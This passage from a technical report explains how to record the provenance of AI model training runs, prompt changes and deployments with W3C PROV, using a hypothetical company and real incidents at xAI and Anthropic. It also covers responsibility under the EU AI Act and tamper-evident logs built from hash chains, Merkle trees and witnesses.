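The time xAI published for the prompt change is uncertain by an hour. California was on daylight time in May, so "3:15 AM PST" means 11:15 UTC if taken literally, but 10:15 UTC if xAI meant local time. An hour's error could cause an audit to attribute thousands of replies to the wrong prompt.

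xAI then began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change, as IT-Online reported. This would help with another edit to the prompt, but the next failure began elsewhere. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some code upstream of the bot, and the update brought in a set of deprecated instructions. According to the statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update was live for 16 hours. Grok posted extremist material during that time. xAI said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a passage quoted by Wccftech.

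A hash of the serving code would have changed at 11 p.m. if Birch's equivalent at xAI had counted the upstream code as part of the configuration. A hash of the prompt file could have stayed the same, since the instructions arrived through the code. The best evidence would have been the complete text the model received after every program had added to it. Willison (2025) quotes the part of the statement that identifies three lines at fault, including one that instructed Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI found these lines by experimenting with the instructions, which required their exact wording.

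Marking an entity as invalidated can also lead investigators to miss the cause of an incident. In the July case, if xAI had marked the old instructions as invalidated when it stopped using them, an investigator who searched only for entities still available on 7 July would have missed the cause.

### Claude's faults in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that made some replies from its Claude models worse in August and September 2025. All three were in the infrastructure that serves the models.

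| Fault | When | What would have shown it | What would have missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for very long inputs | From 5 August; Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September | A configuration identifier for each reply | A timeline of model releases, or any record that identifies configurations by time alone |
| A wrong setting on one type of chip sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies | 25 August to 2 September | A hash of the settings on each server | One settings entry for the whole service |
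| New code for choosing words exposed a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip | Late August; Anthropic began to roll the code back on 4 September | A hash of the serving code | Hashes of the weights and prompts |

The misrouting shows why a timestamp is not enough. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change to the way Anthropic spread traffic among servers then increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first ("sticky" routing), some customers had repeated trouble while others had none.

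Anthropic wrote that it had no clear way to connect the complaints with its recent changes. With an identifier on every reply, engineers could have compared the complaint rates of the two types of server. This comparison might not have worked in early August, when few requests were affected and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy controls also limited which conversations its engineers could read, but an identifier would have let them sort complaints without reading the text.

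The compiler fault would have been harder to investigate even with a good record. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a fault that sometimes dropped the most probable next word. When they rewrote the code in August 2025, they removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper problem. The new failures occurred only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the chips process together). They also depended on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code there as a precaution.

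A hash of the serving code would have shown when this change happened, but not why it caused harm. To reproduce a reply, an investigator would also need the compiler version, its options, the type of chip and the batch size. The batch size can vary from one reply to the next, so it belongs in each reply's log entry. Anthropic dates the rewrite to 25 August in one passage and 26 August in another. A recorded deployment time would resolve the discrepancy.

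A similar case followed in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced weeks of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The changes did not affect the API or the model weights, so a record of only the API and weights would have missed all three.

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, the setting for how much the model works through a problem before it replies, from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April, according to The Decoder. A hash of the default settings would have shown the change.
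- On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear the model's old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. In the passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic explains that a bug instead cleared it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited replies to 25 words between tool calls, as LeadDev reported, and removed it four days later. A hash of the prompt would have shown this, although Anthropic says that the instruction did its damage in combination with other prompt changes. An investigator would therefore need the whole prompt and not only the new line.

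A configuration identifier would not be enough to investigate the second change. Two customers could have used the same version of the software on the same afternoon, under the same identifier, and only the one who had taken a long break would have had the problem. To tell which replies were affected, an investigator would need the text that the model received on each turn, or at least a log of what the software had removed from it.

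InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes the three changes as overlapping, but by the published dates only the first two were ever in force together, from 26 March to 7 April. None was in force between 10 and 16 April. A dated list of configurations makes that gap easy to find. If the complaints continued during the gap, either some customers had not yet installed the corrected version or something else was wrong.

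## Recording who was responsible and joining records from several organisations

An investigator can't learn whom to interview from a record of only weights, prompts and dates. At Birch, an engineer launched the run that produced B2, a manager approved it and an automated pipeline carried it out. Alder supplied the base weights, and a customer may have built something on B2.

### The people and software behind B2

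Call the engineer Ines and the manager Oskar. Birch might add these lines to its record of `ex:prefer`, the run that produced B2.

```
agent(ex:ines, [ prov:type='prov:Person' ])
agent(ex:oskar, [ prov:type='prov:Person' ])
agent(ex:pipeline-3, [ prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent' ])
agent(ex:birch, [ prov:type='prov:Organization' ])

wasAssociatedWith(ex:prefer, ex:ines, ex:config-11, [ prov:role="launched the run" ])
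wasAssociatedWith(ex:prefer, ex:pipeline-3, ex:config-11, [ prov:role="carried out the run" ])

activity(ex:approve, 2026-05-27T14:00:00Z, 2026-05-27T14:20:00Z)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:approve, ex:oskar, -, [ prov:role="approver" ])
used(ex:approve, ex:config-11, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:approval-41, ex:approve, 2026-05-27T14:20:00Z)
used(ex:prefer, ex:approval-41, 2026-05-28T07:00:00Z)

actedOnBehalfOf(ex:pipeline-3, ex:ines, ex:prefer)
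actedOnBehalfOf(ex:ines, ex:birch, ex:prefer)
actedOnBehalfOf(ex:oskar, ex:birch, ex:approve)
```

The role in each association states what the agent did in the activity. Oskar has no association with the run because he had finished his part the day before. His approval is a separate activity with its own times, and its `used` line identifies the exact configuration he approved. If Ines had changed a setting that evening and launched `ex:config-12` instead, an auditor could see that nobody had approved what ran. Birch should include the line in which the run uses the approval only if the pipeline checks for an approval before starting the run. Oskar approved only the training, so the approval to put B2 into service on 9 June needs its own lines.

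The delegation lines record that the pipeline acted for Ines and that Ines acted for Birch. The last item in each line limits the delegation to one activity. Birch should be careful about adding managers, because PROV's constraints let a program infer from a delegation that both agents had a part in the activity. Adding `actedOnBehalfOf(ex:ines, ex:oskar, ex:prefer)` would therefore let a program infer that Oskar had a part in the training run.

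Attributing an entity to an agent also implies that the agent took part in the activity that generated it, so Birch can attribute B2 to itself but shouldn't attribute it to Alder. The derivations that lead from B2 back to B0 already show Alder's contribution.

W3C also allows an association with no named agent, which records that somebody followed a plan without identifying them. This is reasonable when a run's logs are gone, but someone could also easily use it to keep a name out of an audit, so Birch should record why the agent isn't named.

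### What the graph leaves to a court

W3C deliberately gave PROV no way to state how much responsibility each agent bears. In W3C's example, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university, and all of them are responsible in some way.

Suppose the reward model R1 did give high scores to confident medical advice, whether or not the advice was correct. The graph would show that Oskar spent twenty minutes on the approval and that Ines launched the run the next morning. It couldn't show whether a careful manager would have taken longer, or whether Ines had tried to warn him. A court would need emails, testimony and some idea of normal industry practice before it could find anyone negligent.

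Written policies help because they set out who should have been involved. Providers of general-purpose models can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, providers of models with systemic risk allocate four responsibilities, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. They must describe the allocation in their safety frameworks. An auditor could compare the framework with the association lines. If a safety director owns a risk under the framework but appears in none of the approvals, the auditor could ask why.

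### Changes made by AI agents

AI agents now do much of the routine work of developing models, so Ines may not have written `ex:config-11` herself. Suppose she asked an AI agent to adapt an earlier configuration.

```
agent(ex:helper-7, [ prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent', ex:manifest="sha256:d81c..." ])
activity(ex:edit-config, 2026-05-27T10:05:00Z, 2026-05-27T10:11:00Z)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:edit-config, ex:helper-7, ex:request-7)
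used(ex:edit-config, ex:config-10, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:config-11, ex:edit-config, 2026-05-27T10:11:00Z)
actedOnBehalfOf(ex:helper-7, ex:ines, ex:edit-config)
```

The plan is Ines's request, `ex:request-7`, so an investigator can compare what she asked for with the file she got. The manifest hash identifies the AI agent's own weights, prompt and tools. PROV lets an agent also be an entity, so Birch can record how the AI agent was made. The delegation line doesn't show that Ines read the file before she launched the run. If she did, Birch can record her review as another activity.

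PROV-AGENT, the extension by Souza and colleagues that records calls to a model, makes the AI agent a subclass of the PROV agent. Each use of a tool is an activity associated with the AI agent, and PROV's `wasInformedBy` relation links that activity to the model calls that informed it. PROV-AGENT attributes the model's responses to the AI agent. An investigator who found a bad setting in `ex:config-11` could therefore trace the file back to the tool that wrote it, then to the model's response and the prompt.

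Souza and colleagues designed PROV-AGENT for scientific workflows, but most of it would suit a training pipeline too. Its main weakness for an audit is that the first implementation records only the AI agent's identifier and name, and the same name may refer to a different model a week later. The design has room for version details, and Birch should record them. PROV-AGENT also connects people and organisations to a whole campaign, so Birch would need its own delegation line to show who set a particular task.

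*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works relevant to tracing what AI agents do. It defines nine relations and maps them to PROV. Three come from PROV unchanged, four give a PROV relation a stronger meaning, and two are new.

| Relation | Meaning | Relation to PROV |
|---|---|---|
| Use | A step received an item | Inherited from `used` |
| Generate | A step produced an item | Inherited from `wasGeneratedBy` |
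| Derive | The content of one item was made from another's | Inherited from `wasDerivedFrom` |
| Depend-on | A step would have gone differently without an item or an earlier step | Specialised from `used` |
| Trigger | Something caused a step to happen at all | Specialised from `wasInformedBy` |
| Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | Specialised from revision |
| Invalidate | Later evidence made an item unfit to rely on, though the item still exists | Specialised from `wasInvalidatedBy` |
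| Support | An item gives good reason to accept a claim or take an action | New |
| Contradict | Two items cannot both be right | New |

The difference between Use and Depend-on matters most for responsibility. If the AI agent read ten old configurations and copied a learning rate from one of them, its log would contain ten uses. Somebody would have to rerun the task with files removed or altered to find the one the agent depended on. The stronger form of Invalidate would also be useful for P8, which Birch withdrew but should keep as evidence.

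Wang and colleagues classify any claim that a particular AI agent was responsible for an outcome as an inference. A log can show that the AI agent sent a message, but not that events would have gone differently without the message. An AI agent's account of its own reasons is even weaker evidence, since a model can cite a document it didn't use or act on one it never mentions. Wang and colleagues treat relations that software logs automatically as the most reliable kind. But such a relation is an asserted link when Birch controls the software, and none of the tracing systems they compared is reported to sign its records or protect them against later edits. Other systems may do so, because the survey started from 15 chosen works and followed citations, and Wang and colleagues don't claim to have found everything.

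### Three companies and three accounts

Suppose Birch lets a business customer, a third invented company called Cedar, train an adapter for B2. Alder knows how it made B0, Birch knows how it made B1 and B2, and Cedar knows what data went into its adapter, A9. No company has the whole history, but each can put its part in a bundle, using its own prefix.

```
bundle alder:record
  entity(alder:base-1, [ ex:hash="sha256:3c91..." ])
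  wasGeneratedBy(alder:base-1, alder:pretrain, 2026-01-20T06:00:00Z)
endBundle

bundle birch:record
  entity(birch:B0, [ ex:hash="sha256:3c91..." ])
  wasDerivedFrom(birch:B1, birch:B0)
  wasDerivedFrom(birch:B2, birch:B1)
endBundle

bundle cedar:record
  entity(cedar:base, [ ex:name="birch-2026-06-09" ])
  wasDerivedFrom(cedar:A9, cedar:base)
endBundle

entity(alder:record, [ prov:type='prov:Bundle' ])
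wasAttributedTo(alder:record, alder:company)
entity(birch:record, [ prov:type='prov:Bundle' ])
wasAttributedTo(birch:record, birch:company)
entity(cedar:record, [ prov:type='prov:Bundle' ])
wasAttributedTo(cedar:record, cedar:company)
```

The separate prefixes prevent Alder and Birch from accidentally using the same identifier for different things. PROV treats everything recorded under one identifier as describing one entity, so if both used `ex:config-9` under a shared prefix for unrelated files, joining their records would merge the two files into one entity. But with separate prefixes, the names don't show that `alder:base-1` and `birch:B0` are the same weights.

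Somebody has to connect the separate records. In W3C's example, Bob records the first version of a report, Alice records the second, and an aggregator merges their bundles into a new one. The new bundle has its own name, is attributed to the aggregator and is derived from both originals. A regulator investigating a complaint about Cedar's service could merge the organisations' records in the same way.

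```
bundle audit:joined
  // all the statements from the three bundles, followed by:
  alternateOf(birch:B0, alder:base-1)
  alternateOf(cedar:base, birch:B2)
endBundle

entity(audit:joined, [ prov:type='prov:Bundle' ])
wasAttributedTo(audit:joined, audit:regulator)
wasDerivedFrom(audit:joined, alder:record)
wasDerivedFrom(audit:joined, birch:record)
wasDerivedFrom(audit:joined, cedar:record)
```

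The two `alternateOf` lines are the regulator's own claims, and they differ in strength. The first is based on matching hashes, which the regulator can test by downloading B0 and computing the hash itself. The second is based on a product name, so it is only as reliable as Birch's record of what `birch-2026-06-09` referred to when Cedar trained the adapter.

The joined bundle no longer shows which company made each statement, so the regulator should keep the three original bundles, preferably each signed by its company before being handed over. Alder could include only a hash of its training data in its bundle and show the regulator the data itself if the investigation required it.

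Often the first bundle doesn't exist. A developer who publishes a fine-tune on Hugging Face can name the base model on the fine-tune's page, but the field is optional. It also links to the base model's page rather than to a particular set of weights, so even an accurate entry may leave several candidate sets. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes how people use and customise several versions of the same large model at once, and how nobody can trace the dependencies between later releases without structured provenance.

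### When a modifier takes on a provider's duties

The joined graph shows where Alder's work ended and Birch's began. EU law applies different tests to divide responsibility, depending on whether a company has modified a complete AI system or a general-purpose model.

For systems, the rule is Article 25 of the AI Act. According to the consolidated text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

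- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

If Cedar used Birch's assistant to rank job applicants, the third rule would probably apply. Cedar would then replace Birch as the provider of the resulting system.

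A lineage graph could easily miss a change of purpose. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a company that builds a recruiting tool by sending CVs and a prompt template to a general-purpose system. This change makes the company a provider, even though the model's weights are the same. Birch and Cedar should therefore record the intended purpose as an entity, with versions and approvals like those of a prompt.

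Substantial modification is harder to judge. Changes that the provider foresaw in its first assessment don't count, so, as Schnurr points out, providers can choose strategically how broadly to define that assessment. In PROV, the list of planned changes can be recorded as the plan for each later change, so an auditor can check whether the change stayed within it. Schnurr suggests that official guidance should cover fine-tuning, system prompts that unlock new capabilities, reconfigured filters and even changes to human oversight. Under such guidance, P8 could be a substantial modification of a high-risk system even though Birch wrote it in 25 minutes.

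The legal test applies to one system at a time, which can be too narrow. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one vendor's system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another vendor's system uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm after surgery. The first vendor recalibrates its score under a change plan it declared in advance. This probably isn't a substantial modification, but it may make the alarm less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system. A joined provenance graph would at least show that the alarm depends on the score.

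When another company takes over as provider, the amended Article 25 requires the first provider to help it by supplying technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. This duty does not apply if the first provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Alder supplies a model, not a system, so a different paragraph would govern its dealings with Birch. If Birch's assistant is high-risk, the two companies must agree in writing what information and technical access Alder will provide. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. Birch could use the written agreement to require a signed PROV bundle for B0.

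These duties are not yet in force. The 2026 regulation postponed them along with the other high-risk rules, as the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) shows. The AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, according to Schnurr.

The rules for general-purpose models already apply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Its duties then cover only its changes and the new training data. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ calculations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

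Birch's March fine-tune was far below the threshold. Suppose Alder trained B0, which has 60 billion weights, on 10 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six calculations per weight per token, so the training took about 3.6 × 10²⁴ calculations, and the threshold is a third of that, 1.2 × 10²⁴. If Birch trained on 40,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, three times over, the fine-tune took about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ calculations, or about 1/28,000 of the threshold. If Birch couldn't estimate Alder's figure, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²², which is 36 times lower but still far more than the fine-tune used. Both companies should record the compute of every run, because nobody can apply the test without it.

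The threshold applies only to downstream companies. If Alder trained B0 further itself, the result would count as the same model however much compute it used, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a note by the law firm Orrick. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) observes that neither the guidelines nor the Act settles who must make sure that a modified model complies when the modification is too small to create a new model. Birch's change is that small, as are most fine-tunes. Perhaps nobody has to update the model's documentation in these cases, so an investigator may find that the only record of a fine-tune is whatever the company kept voluntarily.

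The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models.

### PROV and the alternatives

Several other formats could hold part of this record, and companies already use some of them more widely than PROV. C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is best known for signed labels that show where a photo or video came from. CycloneDX and SPDX are formats for a software bill of materials, a list of a product's components. SLSA describes how a system built a piece of software, usually in a signed statement that follows the in-toto format. In-toto can also specify who may carry out each step.

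| Format | A fine-tune | A prompt change | A responsible person | A signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROV | Yes, with the role of each input | Yes, including when each prompt was in service | Yes, including approval and delegation | No; Birch must sign the file by other means |
| C2PA | Yes, with the base model and dataset as "ingredients" | Partly; a label on a reply can include the prompt | Mainly whoever signs | Built in |
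| CycloneDX | Yes, through a component's ancestors and datasets | Partly; the prompt can be a listed file | Authors and suppliers, but not delegation | Optional, built in |
| SPDX 3 | Yes, through relations for descent and training data | Partly; the prompt can be a listed file | People, organisations and software | Separate |
| SLSA with in-toto | Yes, with the base weights and data as inputs | Yes, as a step that turns one file into another | SLSA names the build system; in-toto can tie a step to a person's key | Built in |

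All five can describe Birch's March fine-tune, so adapters are a better test. In C2PA's guidance, an adapter has the same two ingredients as any fine-tune, the base model and the new data. But a developer can describe the base model and adapter running together as either one fine-tuned model or an ensemble of two models, and C2PA has not yet published guidance on how to represent an ensemble. In PROV, the base weights and the adapter are two members of a service configuration.

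Cesarano and Monperrus object that SLSA and in-toto can't represent histories with several parents across companies. Their objection applies more to the whole chain than to a single step, because one SLSA statement can list both parents of a merged model as inputs. But the format lacks a way to join Alder's, Birch's and Cedar's statements into one history and keep their disagreements visible.

The best argument for PROV is that it can express the training run, the approval, the rollback and three companies' conflicting accounts in one graph, while the other formats would each need additions to do the same. But PROV is so general that it doesn't prescribe roles, hashes or labels for a fine-tune, so Alder and Birch could both write correct PROV that no program could join. It also has no signatures, which is a serious omission when the company under investigation wrote the record.

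The case for the other formats is mostly practical. Many software companies already produce bills of materials, and C2PA notes that a 2021 US executive order required them for software bought by the federal government. Build systems can issue signed SLSA statements automatically. A small company that fine-tunes one model twice a year and has no AI agents changing its configurations could probably manage with a signed statement for each run and a dated log of its prompts.

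Birch has a more complicated history, and it can use both formats. Its pipeline should sign an in-toto statement for every run and deployment as it happens, and a program should convert those statements to PROV when an investigator needs the whole chain. Birch would have to record Oskar's approval and the delegations separately, since the pipeline can't infer them. It should also keep the signed originals, because an investigator can't check a signature against a converted copy.

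## Detecting contradictions, later edits and omissions in the record

Birch wrote its own record, signed it with its own key and stores it on its own servers. After 14 June, it may also have a reason to want the record to look different. An auditor has to consider four ways in which it could be wrong:

- It could be inconsistent, so that its statements can't all be true.
- Someone could have altered it after the incident.
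- It could be incomplete, because Birch left out a training run or a change.
- It could have been false from the start, through a mistake or a lie.

A company needs different defences against contradictions, later edits and omissions in its records. For example, a log that nobody can secretly alter can still contain entries that were false when they were written.

### Contradictions

*An Online Validator for Provenance* (Moreau, Huynh and Michaelides) describes ProvValidator, a web service that checks a record against PROV's constraints in three steps.

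The program first adds what it can infer. Every entity must have come into existence somehow, so if the record has an `entity` line for B2 but no generation, the program adds a generation with an unknown activity and time.

It then merges statements about the same event. PROV allows only one generation for each pair of entity and activity, so these two lines must describe the same event:

```
wasGeneratedBy(ex:B2, ex:prefer, 2026-06-02T16:10:00Z)
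wasGeneratedBy(ex:B2, ex:prefer, 2026-06-05T11:00:00Z)
```

If one line gave a time and the other a place, the program would combine them. Here the times differ, so the merge fails and the record is invalid. Maria's and the clerk's lines about the flooding report would also fail to merge if somebody put them in one set of statements. But if the second line above named a different activity, the record would pass. PROV lets two activities generate the same entity if they do so simultaneously, and the program ignores clock times when it checks whether they did.

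Finally, the program works out which events must have come before others. For example, a run can't use B1 before B1 exists. The program follows these rules from event to event and rejects the record if any event would have to come strictly before itself. This happens if the record lists B2 as derived from B1 and B1 as derived from B2, because each model would have to be older than the other.

This last check has gaps. Derivation is the only relation for which PROV requires one event to come strictly before another, and its other ordering rules allow the two events to be simultaneous. A record in which one run used B2 to produce B1 and another used B1 to produce B2 would therefore pass if it contained no derivations. Soiland-Reyes pointed out to the working group that a program can't detect violations of time order in a record without derivations. Even the circular derivation passes if the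 record has no `entity` lines or generations for B1 and B2, because the program then has no generation events to order. Birch should therefore write an `entity` line for every entity, and a derivation whenever it makes one thing from another.

Timestamps that are merely out of order can also pass validation, as in the record where P7 was used eight hours after it was invalidated. ProvValidator can export the order of events it infers, so an auditor could write a short program to compare that order with the timestamps.

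The validator correctly classified all 168 cases (101 valid and 67 invalid) in the test suite that the W3C working group adopted. Its running time can grow with the cube of the record's size, so a record ten times as long could take a thousand times as long to check. An auditor should probably check the training and deployment records first and add individual replies only where they matter.

Contradictions between companies are harder to find, because the standard treats each bundle separately. De Nies states that no bundle can affect whether another is valid. Suppose Alder and Birch each record a file of sample replies:

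```
bundle alder:record
  entity(alder:base-1)
  entity(alder:samples)
  wasDerivedFrom(alder:base-1, alder:samples)
endBundle

bundle birch:record
  entity(birch:B0)
  entity(birch:replies-0)
  wasDerivedFrom(birch:replies-0, birch:B0)
endBundle
```

The hashes show that `alder:samples` and `birch:replies-0` are the same file. Alder says it trained B0 on this file, but Birch says B0 wrote it. At least one company is wrong, yet both bundles are valid. Copying the statements into one bundle and linking the matching names with `alternateOf` doesn't expose the contradiction, because PROV sets no order between alternates. The regulator has to replace each pair of names with a single name before running the check. It should do this only where the hashes match, since a wrong match could create a contradiction that neither company made.

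*Semantics of the PROV Data Model* (Cheney, 2013) shows that a record is valid if some possible history would make all its statements true, so a false record passes every check if it is consistent. Birch could train B2 on one file of practice questions and record another without breaking any of PROV's rules. An invalid record is also weak evidence of dishonesty, because two honest engineers working from separate notes are probably more likely to contradict each other than one careful liar is to write an inconsistent record.

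### Hash chains

*VCAUSE* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that 72% of security analysts have encountered tampering with logs. A digital signature protects Birch's record against edits by outsiders, but Birch holds the key and can sign a new version at any time.

A hash chain makes editing the log harder because each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. Correcting entry 501 changes its hash too, so the editor has to update every later entry as well.

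*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) presents a small Python library that keeps such a chain for AI-assisted work. The library records six kinds of event, including data transformations, model outputs and human approvals, and links each event to the ones it depended on. Recording an event took 22.42 microseconds, 93 times as long as the 0.24 microseconds needed to add the same information to an ordinary list. At that speed, one processor core can still record about 44,600 events a second. Checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds.

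Nakrani also tested whether the library would detect tampering. In each of 2,000 trials, a program edited a field, swapped two events, deleted one or inserted a forged one, and the library detected the change every time. But the trials didn't include the attack Birch is best placed to carry out, changing an entry and then recomputing every later hash. At AuditWeave's speed, Birch could rebuild a chain of a million entries in under a minute, and the result would pass the check. A plain hash chain also passes if someone cuts off its last entries. Nakrani acknowledges that somebody who controls the storage can rebuild the chain. The remedy is to regularly give the latest hash to an independent party, which Nakrani leaves to future work.

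### Merkle trees

Once an outsider holds the latest hash, Birch can't rebuild the chain without being caught. But to check a single entry, the outsider would need a copy of the whole log, which Birch may not want to hand over. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing the entries in pairs.

```
               root
             /      \
         h12          h34
        /   \        /   \
      h1     h2    h3     h4
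      |      |     |      |
   entry 1   2     3      4
```

Here h3 is the hash of entry 3, h34 is the hash of h3 and h4 together, and the root is the hash of h12 and h34. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, Birch supplies the entry, h4 and h12. The outsider hashes the entry to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, and combines that with h12. If the result matches the root the outsider already holds, entry 3 was in the log and hasn't changed.

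Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. The proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The outsider learns nothing about the other entries except these hashes.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order. If the log above grows to six entries, its new root is the hash of the old root combined with h56, the hash for the two new entries. Birch supplies h56, and the outsider hashes the old root with it and compares the result with the new root. When the old log's size isn't a power of two, the proof needs more hashes, but still only about 20 for a log of a million entries.

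In an append-only log, anyone with an earlier root can detect whether someone has altered or removed an earlier entry. The root has to come with the number of entries, and Birch should sign both.

### Different logs for different people

Birch could still keep two logs, showing the regulator one in which B2's training used harmless practice questions and Cedar one in which it used the real questions. Each log would grow consistently and pass every check, so neither the regulator nor Cedar would notice the contradiction until they compared the logs' roots.

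Witnesses prevent this by making the comparison routine. A witness is an independent organisation that keeps the last root it saw from Birch. When Birch sends a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs the new root only if the proof is correct. The regulator and Cedar then refuse any root without the witness's signature. Birch can't get signatures for both logs unless the witness colludes or somebody steals the witness's key, so requiring signatures from several witnesses with no ties to Birch is sensible.

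The Internet Engineering Task Force published a general design for such services, known as SCITT, in June 2026. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) notes that similar logs are already used to deal with inconsistent claims about the digital certificates that identify websites, but that supply chains had no common architecture. Under SCITT, a company signs a statement about a product and sends it to a transparency service, which adds it to a log and returns a receipt. Birch could submit each run's signed PROV file and keep the receipt with it. The design doesn't require statements to use PROV or any other particular format.

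A witnessed root shows that an entry existed by a certain time, but not when the recorded event happened. If Birch added the entry for its March fine-tune on 15 June, an auditor could tell from the entry's position in the log that Birch had added it after the incident, whatever date it contained.

### Birch changes an entry

Suppose Birch sends its latest signed root to business customers every night, and Cedar saves the one for 3 June. By then, the log includes the record of `ex:prefer`, the run that produced B2 on 2 June. According to this entry, the run used the practice questions in `ex:questions-3`.

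On 16 June, two days after the harmful advice, someone at Birch replaces the hash of `ex:questions-3` in that entry with the hash of a milder set of questions, then recomputes the whole tree and signs the new root. Cedar asks for a proof that this log continues the one from 3 June, and Birch can't produce one. Cedar's ability to prove what happened depends on what it saved.

| What Cedar saved on 3 June | What Cedar can prove |
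|---|---|
| The root, without a signature | Nothing to anyone else, because Cedar could have invented the root |
| The root with Birch's signature | That Birch signed a different history on 3 June, which Birch's new log doesn't continue |
| The signed root, the entry for `ex:prefer` and its proof | That the entry named the original questions on 3 June |
| All of these, and a witness's signature on the root | The same, even if Birch claims that somebody stole its key and signed the root later |

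With only a signed root, Cedar can't tell which entry changed, what it used to contain, or whether damaged storage caused the mismatch. Customers should therefore ask for the full entry and its proof when they receive a model, rather than after an incident.

Cedar can't prove that the original entry was true. Perhaps Birch recorded the wrong file on 2 June and was correcting an honest mistake. It should then have left the old entry alone and added a new one:

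```
entity(ex:record-B2-corrected, [ prov:type='prov:Bundle' ])
wasDerivedFrom(ex:record-B2-corrected, ex:record-B2, [ prov:type='prov:Revision' ])
wasGeneratedBy(ex:record-B2-corrected, -, 2026-06-16T11:00:00Z)
wasAttributedTo(ex:record-B2-corrected, ex:ines)
```

An auditor would see both versions, the date of the correction and the person who made it.

The root from 3 June also does not protect later entries, such as the one for P8. If Birch had published its next root on 30 June, it would have had more than two weeks after the incident to rewrite that day's entries without leaving a trace. Birch's nightly roots reduce that window to a few hours, but P8 was in service for only eight hours, so hourly roots would be better. A year of hourly roots takes about 280 kilobytes, not counting signatures.

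### Signing a graph

These methods depend on exact characters, but people can write the same PROV graph in many ways. Birch could reorder the lines, convert the file from PROV-N to another format, or split one generation into two lines, one with the time and one with the place. These versions are equivalent under PROV, but their hashes differ, so a faithful copy could look like a forgery.

Moreau's *A Canonical Form for PROV Documents* proposes a single standard way to write any PROV graph. A program makes the relevant inferences, merges matching statements, sorts the result and writes it out in full. Birch then signs that version. Anyone who receives the record in another format can convert it to the canonical form and check the signature.

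Moreau's canonical form for PROV covers invalid records as well as valid ones. PROV's own constraints define a similar "normal form", but a record doesn't have one if the merging step fails. Covering invalid records matters in an audit because a record that contradicts itself may be the evidence, and the auditor needs to prove who signed it. On a laptop, a file of 163 statements took about 2.3 milliseconds to read, 1 millisecond to convert to canonical form and 11 milliseconds to sign.

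W3C has since adopted a canonical form for RDF, a general format for graphs on the web that can also hold PROV. Longley, Kellogg and Yamamoto (2024), in *RDF Dataset Canonicalization*, explain that the difficult part is handling nodes with no permanent name, which a program can identify only by their connections. Somebody could deliberately construct a graph that takes unreasonably long to process, and the standard allows software to stop and treat it as an attack. Birch can avoid most of this difficulty by naming every use and generation, as in `ex:u7` and `ex:g3`. The RDF method doesn't apply PROV's rules, so the split and combined versions of a generation would still have different hashes.

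Birch often needs neither method. W3C's *RDF Dataset Canonicalization and Hash Working Group* notes that checking the file's hash is enough when the recipient uses the file exactly as it arrived. Birch could log the hash of each original PROV file and treat every converted version as a working copy. The canonical form is worth the extra work when several companies store and exchange records in different formats.

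### Records signed by hardware

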